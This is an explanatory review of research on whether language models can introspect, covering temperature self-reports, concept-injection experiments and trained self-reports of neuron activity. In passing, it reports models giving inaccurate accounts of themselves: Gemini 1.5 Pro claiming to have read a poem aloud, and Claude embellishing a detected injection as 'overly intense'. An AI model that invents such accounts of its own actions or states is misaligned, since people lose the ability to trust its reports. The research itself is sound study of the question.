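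Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for later layers to put it into words. In support of this, they found that a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. If they are right, next-token probabilities are badly placed for self-report, because they take their final form only after the last layer. (This extension to probabilities is a conjecture. As the probing studies found, activations at the end of a sentence still contain much of the information about its probability.)

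There are plausible reasons why a model might report other facts about itself accurately even though it fails on probabilities, but none of them justifies trusting what it says about feelings. Developers can't check reports of feelings during training, so they can only reward the model for sounding acceptable, and the training text contains many human descriptions of feelings to imitate.

How far trust should fall depends on how much it rested on the idea of general self-access. Suppose a reader thought there was a 30% chance that models have such access, and expected the language experiments to miss it half the time because of their limited power. If models without access always produce a null result, the probability of general access after that result is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18%. The numbers are invented to illustrate why one negative result of this kind should lower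 confidence without removing it. A reader who trusted reports about feelings for some other reason would have less reason to change her mind.

### Temperature and the dispute over definitions

Researchers disagree about what a model would have to do to count as introspecting, and much of the dispute has centred on one setting. Before the software picks the next token, it can sharpen or flatten the model's probabilities. If a token has probability pᵢ at the neutral setting of 1, its probability at sampling temperature T is:

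pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the software nearly always picks one of the first two words. A temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which makes the text more varied and sometimes garbled.

The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model never receives the temperature's value. The setting affects only which words the software picks. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having a temperature when Comşa and Shanahan asked it to estimate the setting. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They count a correct answer as a minimal case of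 introspection, because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer.

This fits Comşa and Shanahan's looser definition of introspection, which draws on theories that people learn about their own minds partly through the same reasoning they apply to others. The definition still excludes some reports. After writing a poem, Gemini 1.5 Pro claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it can't do. They attribute this claim to imitation of human writers.

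Song, Lederman and colleagues object that anyone can read a sentence about elephants and guess the model's temperature. They value introspection because we could learn things from it that an external evaluator couldn't find out as easily, and a guess from public text doesn't offer that. They therefore compare the model with outsiders who use no more computation than it does. Their definition doesn't require perfect reliability. If a model could read its temperature from its internal configuration, and an outsider would need much more computation to find it, the model would count as introspecting.

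The researchers first tested what the models' temperature reports depend on. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*. The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for 567 responses per model. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about a fictional creature than about an elephant.

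In the comparison with outsiders, neither the models that wrote the sentences nor the other models beat chance. This comparison used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. The models didn't beat chance either when each judged its own sentences afresh, from the prompt and the sentence alone.

This is good evidence that these models can't report their temperature, but much weaker evidence about self-access in general. If neither a model nor an outside observer can do a task, the task can't show which has better information. Models are also unlikely to have access to temperature, because the setting never enters the network. String probabilities are a fairer test because the model does compute them.

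The competing definitions give different verdicts on a correct temperature report that the model infers from its own sentence. The table includes two stricter definitions from researchers who study altered activations:

| Source | What introspection requires | Does the temperature report count? |
|---|---|---|
| Comşa and Shanahan | An accurate report with a causal link to the state | Yes |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | A process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with equal or less computation | No, because an outsider can read the same sentence |
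| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Accuracy, dependence on the state, a route that bypasses the model's own output, and an internal representation of the state as such | No, because the route runs through the output |
| Singh and colleagues | Information that the input does not reveal, and internal states that represent other internal states | No, because the sentence is part of the input by then |

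Which definition to use depends on the purpose. The looser definition covers useful abilities such as a model reading its own output and noticing that it is rambling. When a model reports goals or feelings, people want to know whether it can tell them something they couldn't learn from its behaviour. Answering that question requires a definition that includes an outside observer.

### Injecting a concept

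*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, avoided the problem of public evidence by changing a model's internal state without changing its prompt. Lindsey used a list of 50 words, including "dust", "poetry" and "sadness". To get a pattern for "dust", he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one, while adding the "dust" pattern to its activations. An observer who read only the prompt could not know whether he had added the pattern.

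A second model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The order matters because the injected pattern may make a model start talking about dust and then infer from its own words that the thought was injected. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

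The other 80% or so of trials failed. In one of the stranger failures, the model had the pattern for "ocean" in its activations but denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

In the concept-injection experiments, no base model correctly identified injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms in trials without an injection. This supports the idea that access depends on how developers train a model. It also matters for the language experiments because their closest controls, the OLMo seed variants, were all base models.

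Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary use. He inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also added the "bread" pattern to the activations that came before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations.

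Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent the details around a correct detection. For example, Opus 4.1 said that one injected thought felt "overly intense". The experiment can verify that the model detected an injection and named the right concept, but not its description of how the injection felt.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. The ranges below, which exclude incoherent replies, show how the results varied with the layer at which they added the pattern.

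| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to detect an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Names the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models detected injections far more often than they identified the injected concept. Their wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words that had little to do with the concept. If the models had partial information about it, their errors would probably be closer, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is.

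Three further experiments support this. In one, the researchers replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, but its detection rate did not rise by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. In another, they stopped adding the pattern once the model began to answer. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Correct names therefore seem to come mostly from the pattern's continuing influence on what the model writes.

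Detection also needs careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where its claims were mostly about itself, it said 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real at such settings. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites further work in which the effect persisted when researchers removed the injected pattern before asking about it.

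A denial can also be misleading. In trials where the models answered that they had detected nothing, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers reversed the preference. A model may therefore contain information about a change that its answer doesn't reflect, just as it may contain information about grammaticality that its answers only partly reflect.

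Lederman and Mahowald compare their result with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice something about their own behaviour and then make up a plausible cause. If models described their feelings this way, a model might detect a real disturbance in its network but call it "anxiety" because that word usually follows in human writing. Its being right that something was unusual would then be little evidence that it was anxious.

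### Altered text and altered activations

Singh and colleagues question even the claim that models notice changes to their activations. In Lindsey's design, every trial is either normal or has an injection, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. They therefore added a "gaslight condition", in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but they injected nothing into its activations.

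When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms. But they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. That test might be unfair, because the models couldn't report that the text had been altered, so the researchers ran another version with three options: altered text, altered activations, or neither. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen strongly preferred "neither". Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern, failed in this version too.

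Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to irregularity in general, not that they lack introspection. They accept that training could probably teach a model to tell the two kinds of change apart, but point out that this ability wouldn't prove introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large, without representing the model's states as such.

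A person can have access to a feeling of unease without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it. Similarly, Singh and colleagues grant that a real internal monitor might not identify where a change came from. Their experiment therefore refutes the specific claim that these models recognise injections as injections. Whether whatever ability remains counts as introspection depends partly on how the term is defined.

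Their other main result is closer to the language experiments. Earlier researchers had given models a false claim, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured from the activations how strongly the model represented the true answer and the false one. They sorted these strengths into three groups, then had the model predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the model's initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers had no information about the conflict between the two answers:

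| Strength to be predicted | Llama 3 70B itself | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B itself | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the true answer | 46% correct | 50% correct | 48% correct | 57% correct |
| Of the false answer | 54% correct | 55% correct | 42% correct | 50% correct |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models, probably because properties such as how common a name is affect how strongly a model holds to a fact. The models may have used the same properties. As with grammar, the models' answers were partly correct about an internal quantity, but an outsider without access to that quantity could answer just as well.

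### Finding where the change is

Newer experiments make the task harder to solve through a general tendency to say yes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, show a model ten labelled words, add a concept to its activations at one of them or at none, and ask which. The text is identical in every case. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over several ways of labelling the words, Llama 3.1 8B found the right one in 44% of trials, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 54% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. (The researchers used the concepts on which each model had done best in earlier trials, so these figures are higher than for concepts in general.)

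They also traced how attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, contribute to the answer. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers redirected these later heads to a different word, the model most often named that word. This is direct evidence that the report depends on an internal trace of the injection. Nobody has yet provided such evidence for grammaticality judgments and string probabilities.

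Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count noticing an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change through an internal route and involves more than translating the change directly into words.

However, the trace may be very easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran a similar test with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B and trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. They used a strong injection, four times the typical size of the activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right in 98.3% of trials while the model was at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe was right in 99.1% of trials and the model in 89.6%. Even before any training, with random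 parameters, the probe was right in 37.2%.

A model that reports the location correctly may therefore only be passing on a conspicuous trace, which would not require a general ability to inspect its own computation. Whether the model has privileged access also depends on which outsider it is compared with. Aoki and colleagues compare it with an observer who sees only the model's input and output, and OLMo passes that test easily. Song, Lederman and colleagues allow the outsider any method that takes no more computation than the model's own. Applying a trained probe takes almost no computation beyond running the model, and this probe was more accurate than the model's answers. By that definition, the model arguably had no privileged access, though training the probe required 288 labelled trials.

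### What carries over from one kind of state to another

The language experiments support a general rule that a model's correct description of itself doesn't show self-access unless a well-matched outsider describes the model less accurately. The rule also applies outside language, where models seemed to report their sampling temperature and the strength of their beliefs until researchers found that outsiders did no worse on the same tasks.

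The same caution applies to claims that models can control their internal states. In an earlier study, models appeared to shift their internal representations towards moral content on request, but they could do so by writing an obviously moral sentence. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by requiring four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the model a score computed from its activations and told it to maximise the score, without explaining what the score measured. The activations drifted in the same direction whether the score rewarded this, penalised it or was random. Some differences were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

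The same caution applies to Atkinson and colleagues' result on preferences. It shows that a model can come to report accurately how it chooses, and because the weights were random, the reports can't have come from common sense. But a second model with the same training examples might report the weights equally well, and the main comparison didn't include one. The study also provides some evidence that the choices and reports share an internal cause. In 32 pairs of models, the parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in the accurate reporters (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones).

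The language results also give a reason not to generalise from success on one kind of state to another. The clearest evidence comes from *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a single artificial neuron was at a given word. It then tested whether the reports depended on that neuron by replacing its activity with a different value while the model was running, since a faithful report would change to match.

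After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' reports closely matched the neurons' natural activity. But for neurons in late layers, the reports were unrelated to the replaced values unless the word was at the end of the input. The models had learned to estimate a neuron's activity from other information that usually accompanies it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. A model that answers questions about grammar from learned rules would be doing something similar.

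Fine-tuning on examples with replaced values largely solved the problem. The new ability extended to words at other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers absent from the training. If access doesn't generalize from one neuron to another, there is little reason to assume that it generalizes from neurons to goals. Rubin and colleagues found similar limits without fine-tuning. The OLMo model located 89.6% of injections at the first layer, but only 37.7% of those made six layers later.

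Llama 3.1 405B was tested in the language experiments and also detected some injections, but its results on either task are a poor guide to its results on the other.

Reports about feelings are harder still to check, because researchers have nothing to compare them with. Lindsey's list of words included "sadness", so he could inject its pattern and check whether the model named it. But the pattern came from the model's processing of a request to talk about sadness. A model that detects it may have access to its representation of the concept without ever having been sad.
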